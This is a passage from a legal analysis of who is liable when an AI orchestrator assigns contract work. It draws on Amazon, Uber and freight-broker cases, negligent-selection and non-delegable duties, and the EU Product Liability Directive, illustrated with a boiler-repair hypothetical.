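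The boy's lawyers argued that Amazon itself had been careless, because it gave drivers too little training about streets where children play and expected too many deliveries in too little time. They also argued that Amazon was liable for the driver's carelessness because it closely controlled the partner through its rules, monitoring and discipline. Their evidence included Mentor, an app that scores how safely each driver drives. Michael Goldberg, one of the lawyers, said in the ABA Journal article *Lawsuits involving Amazon drivers have brought multimillion-dollar verdicts* that technology can have "just as much control over a worker as a manager".

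In August 2024 the jury accepted both arguments and awarded $16.2 million. According to CVN's *Bradfield, et al. v. Amazon Logistics, et al*, a trial summary from a courtroom video service, the jury put 85% of the fault on Amazon for negligent training, 10% on the driver's side and 5% on the neighbour. It separately found that Amazon had enough control over Fly Fella to be liable for the driver's conduct. The 85% therefore reflects Amazon's failure to provide adequate training, not how much control its software had.

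Bradfield is useful evidence of what can persuade a jury, but it doesn't bind other courts. The two sides had agreed on a minimum and maximum payment before the trial, and the case has since settled. Kevin Foley, a lawyer who defends transport companies, told the ABA Journal that state laws differ too much for the case to set a precedent. Foley compared Amazon to a customer who gives instructions to a cleaning service without becoming the cleaner's employer. The comparison seems weak for a company that tracks its drivers' speed, though it would suit a housing association that tells an engineer which door to use.

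Another jury had already found in 2023 that Amazon controlled essential parts of a contract driver's work. It awarded $44.6 million to an injured motorcyclist in South Carolina, including $30 million in punitive damages. Shay and Nagle describe a case that more closely resembles a long delegation chain. A driver delivering medical supplies for a small contractor killed a woman at a crossing in Fremont, California. The larger company that had hired the contractor was bankrupt. The lawyers found that logistics companies further up the chain could set routes, insist on a driver's dismissal and contact drivers every day. Those companies settled for an eight-figure sum a month before trial. The companies between them and the driver did not protect them, though a settlement does not show how a court would have ruled.

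In Carnwath, which a Massachusetts jury decided in July 2026, the driver of an Amazon-branded van had allegedly fallen asleep, crossed the centre line and hit Malcolm Carnwath's car. Carnwath, then 77, suffered brain injuries and lost a leg. Amazon argued for months that the driver worked only for its partner, Agora Logistics, but accepted liability a week before trial "in order to simplify the trial and conserve judicial resources", according to Insurance Journal's *Jury Awards 78-Year Old Victim $56 Million for Crash* (2026). The jury therefore decided only the amount of damages. Carnwath's lawyers asked for $300 million, Amazon proposed at most $37 million, and the jury awarded $56 million.

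One of Carnwath's lawyers hopes that others will cite Amazon's concession. They can, but the concession applied only to that case, and it sets no precedent because no court ruled on whether Amazon controlled the driver. Amazon may have changed its view of the law, or it may have preferred that the jury not hear several days of evidence about how it manages drivers.

The drivers in all these cases drove vans on set routes, mostly under one company's brand. Plumbers with their own tools and customers are more independent. The Amazon cases are therefore stronger evidence about a network that directs its contractors all day than about one that sends each of them five jobs a month.

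### The joint-employer dispute

A labour case could have tested Amazon's control more formally. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that enforces the law on unions, can treat two companies as joint employers if both have enough control over the same workers. Drivers at Battle-Tested Strategies, an Amazon partner in Palmdale, California, had joined the Teamsters union, and in August 2024 the NLRB's prosecutors concluded that Amazon was their joint employer. The prosecutors issued a formal complaint the next month, and hearings began in September 2025.

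In April 2026, before the hearings finished, the NLRB's general counsel moved to settle. Bloomberg's *Trump Labor Board Pushes to Settle Major Amazon Contractor Case* (2026) reported that this would avert a possible landmark ruling. *Contested Amazon Joint Employer Deal Gets Judge's OK* (Campbell, 2026) reported that an NLRB judge approved the deal on 18 May over the union's objections. The deal entitles about 84 people to two weeks' pay and disclaims joint-employer status for Amazon. FreightWaves' *Amazon scores big win at NLRB over whether it's a joint employer* estimated the total cost at about $250,000.

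On 28 May the Teamsters asked for permission to appeal. In early August the docket for the NLRB's *Amazon.com Services, LLC and its agent Amazon Logistics, Inc* still listed the case as open, with no ruling on the request. Democrats on the House Education and Workforce Committee complained in a letter of 1 September that the general counsel had also offered Amazon a settlement in another joint-employer case in June, again without any admission. A ruling in the drivers' favour now looks less likely because the Senate confirmed a third Republican board member in August. Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift* predicts that the board will reconsider many union-friendly precedents.

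Even a final ruling would not have decided who pays for a road accident, because joint-employer status concerns duties to workers, such as bargaining with their union. An injured pedestrian would still have to prove control under the law of negligence and agency. But some of the same evidence of control would be relevant in both kinds of case, so a detailed ruling could have helped lawyers in injury cases.

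### Uber and the appearance of control

On 5 February 2026, the jury in Dean's case held Uber liable for $8.5 million because the driver was Uber's apparent agent, although it rejected the claims for negligence and defective design. One juror told Courthouse News that the driver had no obvious red flags when hired. The juror also thought Dean could easily believe that the driver was an Uber employee, since Uber uses the phrase "your Uber driver" on its own social media.

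The verdict came from the first federal test trial in a group of nearly 3,400 similar cases. Uber said it would appeal (Grantham-Philips and Golden, 2026, *Uber ordered to pay $8.5 million after being found liable*). In March it also asked the trial judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that Arizona law does not allow liability on this basis (Kang, 2026, *Uber Says $8.5M Bellwether Sex Assault Verdict Can't Stand*). The verdict may not survive, and a jury's decision does not bind other courts.

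Other Uber cases have had different results on different legal theories. *Uber's Fight Over Sexual Assault Claims* (Brown, 2026) compares three trials. In September 2025, a San Francisco jury found Uber negligent but decided that its negligence was not a substantial factor in the assault, so Uber won. In April 2026, a North Carolina jury awarded $5,000 after the judge ruled that Uber was a common carrier, a public transport business with its own duty to carry passengers safely. The plaintiff therefore did not need to show that Uber controlled the driver. Uber settled the next scheduled federal test case in October, just before opening statements, according to Law360's *Uber Settles Bellwether In Sex Assault MDL Before Trial*.

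In July 2026 an arbitrator, Richard Stone, reached a broader conclusion about Uber's drivers. He held the company vicariously liable for a driver's negligence and awarded $40 million to the parents of Emily Normandin-Parker, a 23-year-old passenger. In August 2023 the driver had stopped on the narrow strip between a California highway and its off-ramp after another passenger vomited in the car. During the argument that followed, traffic killed Normandin-Parker. The decision sets no precedent (Fortune, *Arbitrator says Uber was 'vicariously liable' for a driver's negligence*, 2026).

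Uber had relied on Proposition 22, a 2020 ballot measure that lets it classify California drivers as independent contractors. According to *Uber ordered to pay $40 million after stranded passenger killed on highway* (Sumagaysay, 2026), Stone replied that the key voter materials did not mention liability for accidents. The measure dealt with what drivers receive, such as benefits, and Stone did not accept that it also took away passengers' rights. A network operator should therefore be wary of assuming that a statute or contract that makes plumbers contractors also settles who pays an injured tenant.

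### The control dilemma

These rules may give companies a reason to supervise their contractors less than they should. The argument assumes that closely directing contractors prevents some injuries, that it makes the hirer more likely to be liable for the injuries that still happen, and that companies respond to the liability they expect. If all three are true, some companies will hold back direction that would have prevented injuries.

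Suppose that when contractors work alone, one gas repair in 10,000 causes a $2 million injury, an average loss of $200 per repair. Directing them closely would cost the operator $20 per repair and halve the risk, reducing the average loss to $100, so it is clearly worth the cost.

The operator may still decide against directing the work. For example, if a contractor can pay only $100,000 of any claim, its payments average $10 per repair without direction, and it adds that amount to its price. If the operator is liable only when it directs the work, leaving the contractor alone costs the operator $10 per repair, while directing the work costs $120 ($20 for the direction and $100 for expected claims). If the operator were liable either way, leaving the contractor alone would cost it $200, so it would choose to direct the work. It would make the same choice if contractors were fully insured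 and passed on the cost, because the price would then reflect the risk.

Jennifer Arlen and W. Bentley MacLeod made a version of this argument in *Beyond Master-Servant* (2005), an economic analysis of vicarious liability. They argued that exempting hirers from liability for contractors' wrongs encourages organisations to use contractors who cannot pay for the harm they cause, and discourages organisations from taking control even where control would reduce harm. Their argument supports making hirers liable for those wrongs whether or not they direct the work. The argument is theoretical and doesn't measure how often companies avoid taking control.

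The first premise is sometimes false, because directing people more closely can cause injuries, as the Bradfield lawyers argued about Amazon's delivery targets. An orchestrator that confidently gives a gas engineer the wrong instructions could be more dangerous than one that leaves the engineer alone. Good direction prevents injuries, but the number of messages is a poor guide to how good the direction is.

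The second premise is too broad, because some safety measures add little or no liability. Inspecting finished work usually does not make a contractor an employee, and many courts would not treat it as retained control either. Where section 414 does apply, an operator can defend itself by showing that it took care. Directing contractors less also does not prevent liability for apparent agency, so a company worried about a verdict like Dean's would have to change its branding.

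The usual reply to the dilemma is that loose supervision can itself be negligent. Bradfield supports this, since most of Amazon's share of the fault was for training drivers too little. A company that has taken charge of part of the work does not avoid liability by doing that part badly.

But the reply is weaker for a company that never directs its contractors. Under section 414, a duty to supervise generally arises only if the hirer has kept some control, so an operator that keeps none may have no such duty, though it can still be liable for negligent selection. The injured person also has to show that better supervision would have made a difference, and the San Francisco claim against Uber failed on that point. The reply is therefore a good reason for a company that already directs its contractors to do it properly, but a weaker reason for a company that has stayed out to get involved.

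Amazon and Uber are also evidence against the simplest version of the dilemma, because neither has stopped directing its drivers. Timothy Lytton, a law professor, explained to the ABA Journal that such companies want the lower costs of using contractors, but their brands depend on consistent service, which requires control. So they tend to keep control and fight over whether their workers are classified as contractors. Uber has added driver selfies and an emergency button while denying that it is responsible for drivers, and it joined other companies in spending more than $200 million on the campaign for Proposition 22.

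The dilemma is probably most serious for safety checks that customers do not notice. A tenant will complain if the engineer arrives three hours late, so the operator has a commercial reason to manage arrival times, but few tenants would know if the engineer skipped a flue test.

Orchestrators make detailed instructions much cheaper to give, so the $20 in the example might fall to a few cents, but the instructions also leave a written record. Shay and Nagle had to go to court for company documents and track down a former employee to prove who controlled the drivers. If an orchestrator had sent every instruction as a message, they might have needed only the log.

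### The boiler case at three levels of instruction

Suppose the contractor in the boiler case fitted the flue carelessly, causing the tenant's $2 million injury. If the contractor had worked carefully, there would be no wrong for which the operator could be vicariously liable, however closely it directed the job.

At the loosest level, the orchestrator tells the contractor only to restore heating and hot water by Friday. The contractor chooses the method, tools and parts, and averages five jobs a month from the operator, which suggests that most of their income comes from elsewhere. Under US or English law, the contractor looks like an independent business, and the operator is probably not vicariously liable. In the US, the tenant could still argue apparent agency, especially if the appointment message promised a visit from "our engineer". If the message carried only the housing association's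 name, the tenant would have that argument against the association instead.

A checklist makes the answer less certain. Suppose the orchestrator requires the contractor to turn off the gas, inspect the flue, take a gas reading and upload a photo before it releases payment. A court could see this as checking that the contractor does what the contract requires, much as Barclays supplied a form without becoming responsible for the doctor. The operator would then gain a safety check and take on little extra liability. But if the contractor uploads a dangerous gas reading and the orchestrator approves the job anyway, the tenant has a strong argument that the operator carelessly used the control it had kept.

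Gas safety law required some of the checks, but that may not help the operator. In Secci v. United Independent Taxi Drivers (2017), a California court held that control required by regulations can count as evidence of agency. A legally required checklist may therefore be relevant in California, though other states may disagree.

At the closest level of control, the contractor wears a camera while the orchestrator decides which part to remove, which tool to use and when to move on. It ends the job if the contractor departs from the instructions. This is control over the manner and means of the work, so a US court could well treat the contractor as the operator's employee for that job. The operator would then be liable for the badly fitted flue even if every instruction was correct and the contractor failed to tighten a joint. If the instruction was wrong, the operator could also be liable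 for its own negligence.

An English court might hesitate even then. Under the test in Barclays, the court considers the whole relationship, and a contractor who does five jobs a month for this operator and otherwise works for other customers may still be running an independent business. The tenant would have a better case if the contractor worked for the operator every day, could not realistically refuse jobs and had no other customers.

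## Care in choosing contractors and duties that cannot be passed on

An operator that does not control how its contractors work can still be liable for negligent selection, which means failing to take reasonable care in choosing them. Suppose an operator hires a roofer who has had three complaints that year about falling tiles, and a tile from the next job hits a pedestrian. Because the operator's own mistake was hiring the roofer, the pedestrian does not have to prove that the operator controlled the roofing work.

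Unlike vicarious liability, negligent selection depends on the operator's own fault. An operator that chose carefully has a full defence to the claim, even if the contractor then did the work badly.

### What the injured person has to prove

The injured person has to prove four things: a duty, a breach of that duty, causation and loss.

Under section 411 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a hirer must take reasonable care in choosing a contractor for work that could physically hurt people if done badly. This duty clearly covers repairing a boiler but usually doesn't cover posing for a photo with a street sign. The hirer also owes it to outsiders, including the tenant in the boiler case.

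Whether the operator breached the duty depends on what it knew and what a reasonable check would have shown. Under the commentary to section 411, an operator should take more care when the work is dangerous or needs special skill. It can probably accept the first applicant to water a tree, but it should confirm that a gas engineer is certified. In the boiler case, looking up the certificate would have shown that it had lapsed, so the tenant should be able to prove breach fairly easily.

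Causation is harder to prove. The tenant has to show that a proper check would have led the operator to send someone else, and that whatever made this contractor a careless choice contributed to the injury. The connection is strong if the contractor lost the certificate after failing a test on flues and then fitted the flue badly, but much weaker if a competent contractor forgot to renew it.

The tenant's $2 million loss meets the last requirement. A tenant who discovered the lapsed certificate but suffered no harm would normally have no negligence claim.

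English law also expects hirers to choose contractors with reasonable care. Under the Occupiers' Liability Act 1957, a building's occupier is not normally liable to visitors for a contractor's faulty repair if hiring a contractor was reasonable and the occupier took reasonable steps to check the contractor's competence and the finished work. An operator advising a landlord on lobby repairs should therefore not rely on the certificate alone.

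### Montgomery v. Caribe Transport

The leading recent US decision on negligent selection concerns trucking. Freight brokers find trucking companies, known as carriers, for sellers of goods and keep the difference between what the customer pays and what the carrier charges. A network operator does roughly the same for a landlord.

In 2017, according to Super Dispatch's *Montgomery v Caribe*, a truck veered off course on an Illinois highway and hit Shawn Montgomery's tractor-trailer, which had stopped at the side of the road. Montgomery lost a leg. The driver of the truck that hit him, Yosniel Varela-Mojena, was carrying plastic pots for Caribe Transport II, and the broker C.H. Robinson had arranged the shipment.

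Montgomery alleged that Caribe had only a "conditional" safety rating from the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) when C.H. Robinson hired it. The agency had allegedly found problems with the qualifications and working hours of Caribe's drivers, and with the company's vehicle maintenance and crash rate. Montgomery argued that C.H. Robinson therefore knew, or should have known, that hiring Caribe was reasonably likely to lead to crashes.

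The lower courts rejected the claim without deciding whether the broker had been careless. They relied on a 1994 federal statute that overrides state laws "related to a price, route, or service" of carriers and, since a 1995 amendment, of brokers. The statute has an exception for states' authority over safety "with respect to motor vehicles", and the parties disputed whether it covered a broker's choice of carrier.

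On 14 May 2026, in *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC, et al* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that the statute's safety exception covers the duty to choose a carrier carefully. Justice Amy Coney Barrett reasoned that this duty "concerns" motor vehicles, most obviously the trucks that will carry the goods. C.H. Robinson objected that this reading would leave the statute with no effect. Barrett replied that the statute would still invalidate state laws on prices or routes that have nothing to do with safety. C.H. Robinson's better objection was that a separate provision on trips within a single state has no safety exception, so brokers would have more protection on those trips than on interstate ones. Barrett admitted that the reason for this difference was not obvious, but followed the text anyway.

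The Court sent the case back to the lower courts without finding C.H. Robinson negligent, and Montgomery still has to prove the claim there. The decision does not change the law for plumbers, because the statute concerns transport.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh's concurrence, which Justice Samuel Alito joined, is more useful to a network operator because it discusses what a careful broker would do. Kavanaugh thought brokers should be able to defend themselves if they acted reasonably and used reputable carriers. He quoted Montgomery's own lawyer as saying that a broker would be fine "if it's asking the hard questions of the carrier". Injured people would also have to prove proximate cause, a close enough connection between the careless choice and the crash.

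Kavanaugh took seriously the brokers' worries that they may often be in a poor position to compare carriers' safety, that lawsuits are expensive even for those who win, and that customers end up paying part of the cost. But federal law required brokers to choose a registered carrier and otherwise set no safety standards for their choice. Only two justices signed the concurrence, and state courts will decide what counts as reasonable, so an operator should not treat the concurrence as a guarantee.

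### The $604 million verdict in Dallas

Ten weeks later, a Dallas County jury found against C.H. Robinson in another case, Lipe v. Lupus Superior. A truck belonging to the carrier Lupus Superior had hit stopped traffic in Mississippi in March 2021, killing three people and injuring two. The jury found the driver, the carrier and the broker negligent and set damages at $604 million.

C.H. Robinson had a better argument for choosing the carrier Lupus Superior than it seems to have for its choice in Montgomery's case. Overdrive's *C.H. Robinson hammered in $604M watershed broker liability case* reports that Lupus Superior had the FMCSA's "Satisfactory" rating and had delivered nearly 270 loads for the broker's customers. But the victims' lawyers presented evidence that federal regulators had flagged the carrier for unsafe driving for more than a year before the crash.

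The two sides disagree about whether a broker could have known this. The Transportation Intermediaries Association, which represents brokers, complained that the jury saw safety data that was not available to brokers. Overdrive reports that the carrier was on an unpublished FMCSA list of high-risk companies. A broker cannot be careless for failing to check a list it has no access to, though it might be careless if it ignored other warnings.

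The verdict is also hard to interpret because it was not only about selection. The victims' lawyers argued that the driver told C.H. Robinson that night about being too sick to continue, and that the broker let the delivery go ahead. That would be a failure to use control, which could have happened however well the broker had chosen the carrier. Commercial Carrier Journal's *Broker Liability Shifts After SCOTUS Ruling & $604M C.H. Robinson Verdict* (2026) describes how hard it is for brokers to oversee carriers properly without taking operational control of them, which is close to the control dilemma. The broker's share of the blame is also unclear. Lockridge (2026), in *$604 Million Verdict Tests Broker Liability After Supreme Court Ruling*, reports that it was the largest of the three shares, while Korczak (2026), in *C.H. Robinson Hit With $604M Verdict After Jury Finds Broker Liability*,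 puts it at 23%.

The verdict was at first advisory, but a Dallas County judge has since confirmed it, according to Law360's *Transpo Tracker*. C.H. Robinson's chief executive, Dave Bozeman, had told investors that the jury based its decision on emotion and that the company would appeal if the verdict became final (Transport Topics' *C.H. Robinson vows appeal of $604 million verdict*). An appeals court could still reduce or overturn it.

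Companies that did not choose the contractor directly have fared better in court. FreightWaves' *Shipper liability takes another Texas setback; CHRW plays offense* reports that Texas has now twice rejected attempts to hold a shipper liable for a crash involving a carrier it did not hire directly, most recently in a case involving Home Depot. By analogy, the housing association could argue that it chose the operator and not the engineer, but it would still need to have chosen the operator with care.

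A contractor can also hand the job to someone the operator never checked. *Texas Judge Remands Broker Liability Suit After Montgomery* (Chiem, 2026) describes a suit over a fatal 2022 crash involving a load that had allegedly been "unlawfully double-brokered", or passed on to another carrier without permission. In June a federal judge sent the suit back to state court because of Montgomery. The suit alleges vicarious liability, but it also points to a practical weakness in selection checks. An orchestrator's check of a plumber's licence does not cover anyone the plumber later sends instead.

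Brokers want Congress to define what checks on a carrier are sufficient. The Motor Carrier Safety Selection Standard Act (H.R. 5337) went to a House committee in September 2025, and Congress Docket's *Motor Carrier Safety Selection Standard Act of 2024* lists no action since. The bill would require brokers and shippers to use only carriers that are registered, have valid operating authority and carry the required insurance, according to FreightWaves' *New legislation could upend truck broker margins*. The FMCSA would run a public website confirming which carriers qualify. In June 2026 the brokers' association also asked the FMCSA to set a selection standard by regulation and to publish its high-risk list.

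An orchestrator could apply a three-item standard like this without error, and operators would know whether they had complied. But a carrier with a terrible crash record could meet all three requirements. Publishing the high-risk list seems the more valuable part of the association's request, because it would give brokers better information as well as a defence.

### When software makes the choice

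The Supreme Court did not discuss whether a person or a program had picked Caribe, so its decision applies to orchestrators only by analogy. A court would look at which records the operator gave the system, what it told the system to prefer and how it tested the results. The careless decision may have come months before the boiler job, when somebody set up the matching step.

Software makes it harder to excuse a missing check. A human dispatcher with 40 calls waiting might reasonably skip some certificate checks, but an orchestrator can look up a certificate in a second if the register allows automated searches. An orchestrator may also have received warnings that no person read. Suppose four tenants wrote that the same engineer had left a smell of gas, but the orchestrator ranked contractors on star ratings alone. A jury could reasonably conclude that the operator had the warnings and failed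 to use them. The operator should keep a copy of the information the orchestrator checked when choosing each contractor, because registers and ratings change.

A ranking rule can also give too much weight to price or speed. Suppose an orchestrator scores contractors out of ten, with price counting for 50%, speed for 40% and safety for 10%. An engineer who scores 9 for price, 9 for speed and 2 for safety gets 8.3. A more expensive and slower engineer with scores of 6, 6 and 9 gets only 6.3, so the orchestrator sends the less safe engineer. The tenant's lawyer could show the jury those weights as evidence of careless selection.

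If safety counted for 50% and the other two for 25% each, the safer engineer would win by 7.5 to 5.5. But a big enough advantage on price and speed could still outweigh a poor safety score. For gas work, it is better to exclude anyone without a valid certificate before scoring.

An operator can explain a formula in court, but a language model that reads 200 profiles and names one engineer may not use one, and the reason it writes down may not be what produced the choice. The operator can still test whether the certificate date affects the choice by rerunning the same job with only that date changed. Because the model's answers may vary, the operator would have to repeat the test many times with the same version of the model. If the model picks the engineer as often with a lapsed certificate as with a valid one, the date is evidently making no difference. An operator that ran such tests on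 old jobs before launch, and fixed any problems it found, would have good evidence of care.

Good average results may help an operator less than it expects. According to Overdrive, C.H. Robinson cited a record of one serious accident claim for every 500 million miles, but it still lost the Dallas case. An orchestrator might choose better than human dispatchers over 1,000 jobs, which would be a good reason to use one, but that would not explain why the operator left out a cheap certificate check.

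### When a check is worth its cost

US courts sometimes judge a precaution by comparing its burden with the harm it would be expected to prevent. In United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden (*B*) is less than the probability of harm (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*), or *B* < *P* × *L*.

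Suppose checking a certificate costs $3 and 2% of certificates have lapsed. On a gas job, a lapse adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of an injury that costs $2 million. The check could therefore prevent an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.001 × $2,000,000, or $40 per job. It would be worth making even if it caught only half the lapses.

On a paint job, a lapse might add only a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of the same loss. The expected saving is then 4 cents, so a $3 check is not worth making. The operator could instead check each contractor once a month, which would cost 60 cents a job if each contractor does five jobs a month. That is still too much for painting. For gas work, a monthly check would be cheaper than checking every job, but it could miss a certificate that expired the day after the check.

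The added risk is the hardest of these figures to estimate. If a lapsed gas certificate adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of injury instead of 1 in 1,000, the expected saving falls from $40 to 40 cents and the check fails the test. Few operators will have enough accidents to know which figure is closer. They may be tempted to pick the convenient one, so a reasoned estimate made before an accident would be more persuasive than one their lawyers produce afterwards.

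The formula also does not account for who benefits and who is harmed. The operator saves the $3, while the tenant, who had no say in the decision, breathes the carbon monoxide. A jury may react badly to a company that knowingly made this trade, even if its arithmetic was right.

An average can also hide how serious the worst outcome would be. With 300 gas jobs a month and no checks, the operator would have about a 7% chance of at least one such injury in a year. The cost would average $12,000 a month, but the bill would be nothing in most years and $2 million in a bad one.

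If a statute requires a certified engineer, the operator cannot defend hiring an uncertified one by showing that certificates are poor value. In many US states, breaking a safety statute can itself establish negligence if the injury is of the kind the statute was meant to prevent, though the tenant still has to prove causation.

### Duties that a hirer cannot pass on

Careful selection is no defence to the breach of a non-delegable duty. Despite the name, the hirer can usually give the work to a contractor, but the hirer is liable if the contractor fails to do what the duty requires. The hirer may then recover the money from the contractor, if the contractor can pay.

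Some of these duties arise because the work is dangerous. In Honeywill and Stein v Larkin Brothers (1934), photographers lit flash powder inside a cinema and set fire to a curtain. The English Court of Appeal held the company that had hired them liable to the cinema's owners. English courts have since confined the rule to exceptionally dangerous work and would probably not apply it to an ordinary boiler repair, which is safe when the engineer does it properly. US courts apply similar rules to work with special or inherent dangers, but states differ on which jobs qualify.

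Other non-delegable duties come from statutes and from the landlord's position. Under the Landlord and Tenant Act 1985, a landlord in England with a typical short lease must keep the heating in repair and proper working order. The landlord normally hires someone to do this but remains responsible to the tenant if the repair is defective. In Srithong v. Total Investment Co. (1994), hot tar from a roofing job leaked into a restaurant and burned someone inside. A California appeal court held that the landlord could not avoid liability by hiring a contractor to repair the roof.

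In the boiler case, these duties could make the housing association liable even though it chose a good operator and had never heard of the engineer. The orchestrator's ranking rule would then matter much less to the tenant's claim against the association. These duties would also weaken the control dilemma, because the association could no longer reduce its liability by staying out of the work.

Courts also impose non-delegable duties towards some people who depend on others for protection. In Woodland v Essex County Council (2013), a ten-year-old pupil suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by outside contractors. The UK Supreme Court held that the education authority's duty extended to the contractors' care of the child. Lord Sumption limited such duties to cases where the victim is vulnerable or dependent, is already in the defendant's care and has no control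 over how the defendant provides it. The defendant must also have given the contractor part of the task of protecting the victim, and the contractor must have been careless in doing that part.

An ordinary tenant is not in a landlord's care in this sense. A nursing home resident comes much closer, but a court would still have to decide whether repairing the boiler was part of looking after the resident or just building maintenance. An operator whose orchestrator sends carers to the same home would have more reason to worry, because carers look after the residents directly.

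### Outsourcing by regulated firms

Financial regulators apply a similar principle to the firms they supervise. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, covers banks, insurers and other financial firms that buy computing services from outside suppliers. Under Article 28, these firms "remain fully responsible" for meeting their obligations under the Act and financial services law. If a bank rents an orchestrator to choose property valuers, and the system causes the bank to breach a regulatory duty, the bank cannot satisfy its regulator by blaming the developer.

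UK regulators have applied the principle to a failed outsourcing project. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system with the help of its main supplier, Sabis, a company in the same group. Many customers could not use their accounts afterwards. In December 2022 the regulators fined TSB £48.65 million, partly because it had not properly managed the risks of relying on Sabis.

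These rules differ from a non-delegable duty in who can enforce them. A regulator can require better checks before anyone suffers a loss, which an injured person usually cannot do. But a fine does not go to the customers, so they need a separate right to compensation, either under the regulatory scheme or through a claim of their own.

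## Liability for defects in the AI system that assigns the work

An operator can take care over its contractors and still send the wrong engineer because the orchestrator it bought doesn't work properly. The tenant may then have a claim against the developer, even though the developer has never dealt with the tenant or the engineer, or worked on the boiler.

A product is defective if it is less safe than people can reasonably expect. Under strict liability, the manufacturer of a defective product has to pay for the injuries it causes, even if the manufacturer took reasonable care. A company that provides a service is normally liable only for negligence. A developer that sells the same orchestrator to 50 landlords looks like a manufacturer. But if its staff also load the operator's contractor records and enter the wrong expiry dates, the mistake looks like a badly performed service, and the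 tenant would have to prove negligence.

An operator can also misuse a sound product. If the operator turns off the certificate check to fill jobs faster, the developer has a good defence, unless the developer should have foreseen this and made the check harder to turn off.

In the boiler case, the tenant's claim against the developer is strongest if the records showed that the certificate had lapsed and the orchestrator ignored the date. If nobody at the operator had asked for a new certificate, the software may have worked properly on bad data. Ranking weights are harder to classify. A 10% weight for safety is the operator's choice if its managers set it, but it looks like part of the product if the developer supplied it as the default.

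### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability rules and expressly counts software as a product. It covers AI systems and software that customers use over the internet (Pliauskaite, 2024, *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*). It excludes free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially.

The developer of an orchestrator is its manufacturer. An operator is also the manufacturer if it builds an orchestrator for its own use or presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its brand on someone else's. The supplier of the orchestrator's AI model can be liable as the maker of a defective component, but it has a defence if the fault lies in the orchestrator's design, for example because the orchestrator never passed the certificate dates to the model. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the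 injured person can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, or someone who takes over their claim, such as an insurer that has already paid them. They can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. The directive excludes property they use only for work, and any data they use for work. The tenant's injury qualifies. The directive does not let the housing association recover the cost of a second visit, or a plumber recover a month's income lost because the orchestrator ranked them last. An engineer burned by the boiler could claim for the burns but not for ruined tools they use only for work.

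The court considers what safety people can expect, taking into account foreseeable use, the product's ability to keep learning and its effect in combination with other products. A product is not defective merely because a better version comes out later.

The tenant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, which would be difficult without access to the orchestrator's internal workings. The directive therefore lets a claimant with a plausible case ask the court to make the developer disclose relevant evidence, such as the matching log. The court must keep the disclosure proportionate. It can protect trade secrets and order the developer to present the evidence in an understandable form.

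If the developer doesn't disclose what it should, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused any damage typical of such a defect. If technical difficulty makes a defect or causal link excessively hard to prove, the claimant can have the court presume it by showing that it is likely. The developer can rebut all these presumptions.

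The engineer's bad work doesn't reduce the developer's liability to the tenant, because a manufacturer's liability isn't reduced when someone else contributes to the damage. A contract can't limit that liability either. A developer may escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge was too limited for anyone to discover the defect. But it can't escape liability by showing that the defect appeared after the sale if the cause was software under its control or its failure to provide a safety update.

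The developer's better argument may be that an orchestrator only provides information. In Krone (2021), a newspaper column mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes, and one reader had a skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held, under the old directive, that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that "send this engineer" is advice too. That argument seems fairly convincing if a dispatcher reads the suggestion and decides whether to follow it, but much less so if the orchestrator books the engineer, approves the photo and pays.

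The directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text set the date at 9 December, which left products launched that day under neither set of rules until a correction in May 2026 closed the gap. Older products stay under the old rules, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update could bring them under the new ones. Replacing the model inside an orchestrator might well count as substantial if it creates a new risk, but fixing a spelling mistake in the orchestrator's messages would not.

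Member states also have to write the directive into national law by 9 December. With less than four months left, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that only three of the 27 had done so: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had draft legislation, seven had taken first steps and five had made no known progress. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands expected to adopt their laws in the autumn, so the total may now be higher. The drafts also differ. Finland will not allow the defence based on the state of knowledge, and Finland and Sweden may make it easier for claimants to show excessive difficulty.

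Delay matters because a tenant generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until a country passes a law implementing the directive, its courts can only interpret existing rules in line with it as far as their wording allows.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have eased the burden of proof in claims based on fault. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. A tenant who sues the developer for a defect can therefore rely on EU rules on evidence, but one who sues the operator for using the orchestrator carelessly will depend on national law.

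The new directive does not apply in Great Britain. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 applies there, but it covers "goods", and it is unclear whether software supplied over the internet qualifies. In 2025 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, announced a review of product liability.

### Product or service in the United States

US product liability is mostly state law and developed around physical objects. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* defines a product as tangible personal property but includes other things if people distribute and use them similarly enough. Courts disagree about whether software meets that test.

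Rodgers v. Christie (2020) is the closest case to a claim over a bad assignment. A New Jersey court had released a man before trial after using a risk-scoring algorithm, and days later he allegedly killed June Rodgers's son. Rodgers sued the foundation behind the algorithm. A federal appeals court held, in a non-precedential decision, that the algorithm was not a product, because it was not distributed commercially and it supplied information and recommendations. A commercial orchestrator is distributed commercially, and one that books engineers itself does more than supply information and recommendations.

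A Florida federal judge was more receptive in Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide. The judge allowed product liability claims against a chatbot app to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The companies later agreed to settle. A complaint that an orchestrator ignores expiry dates is about how the software works, so it fits this reasoning well.

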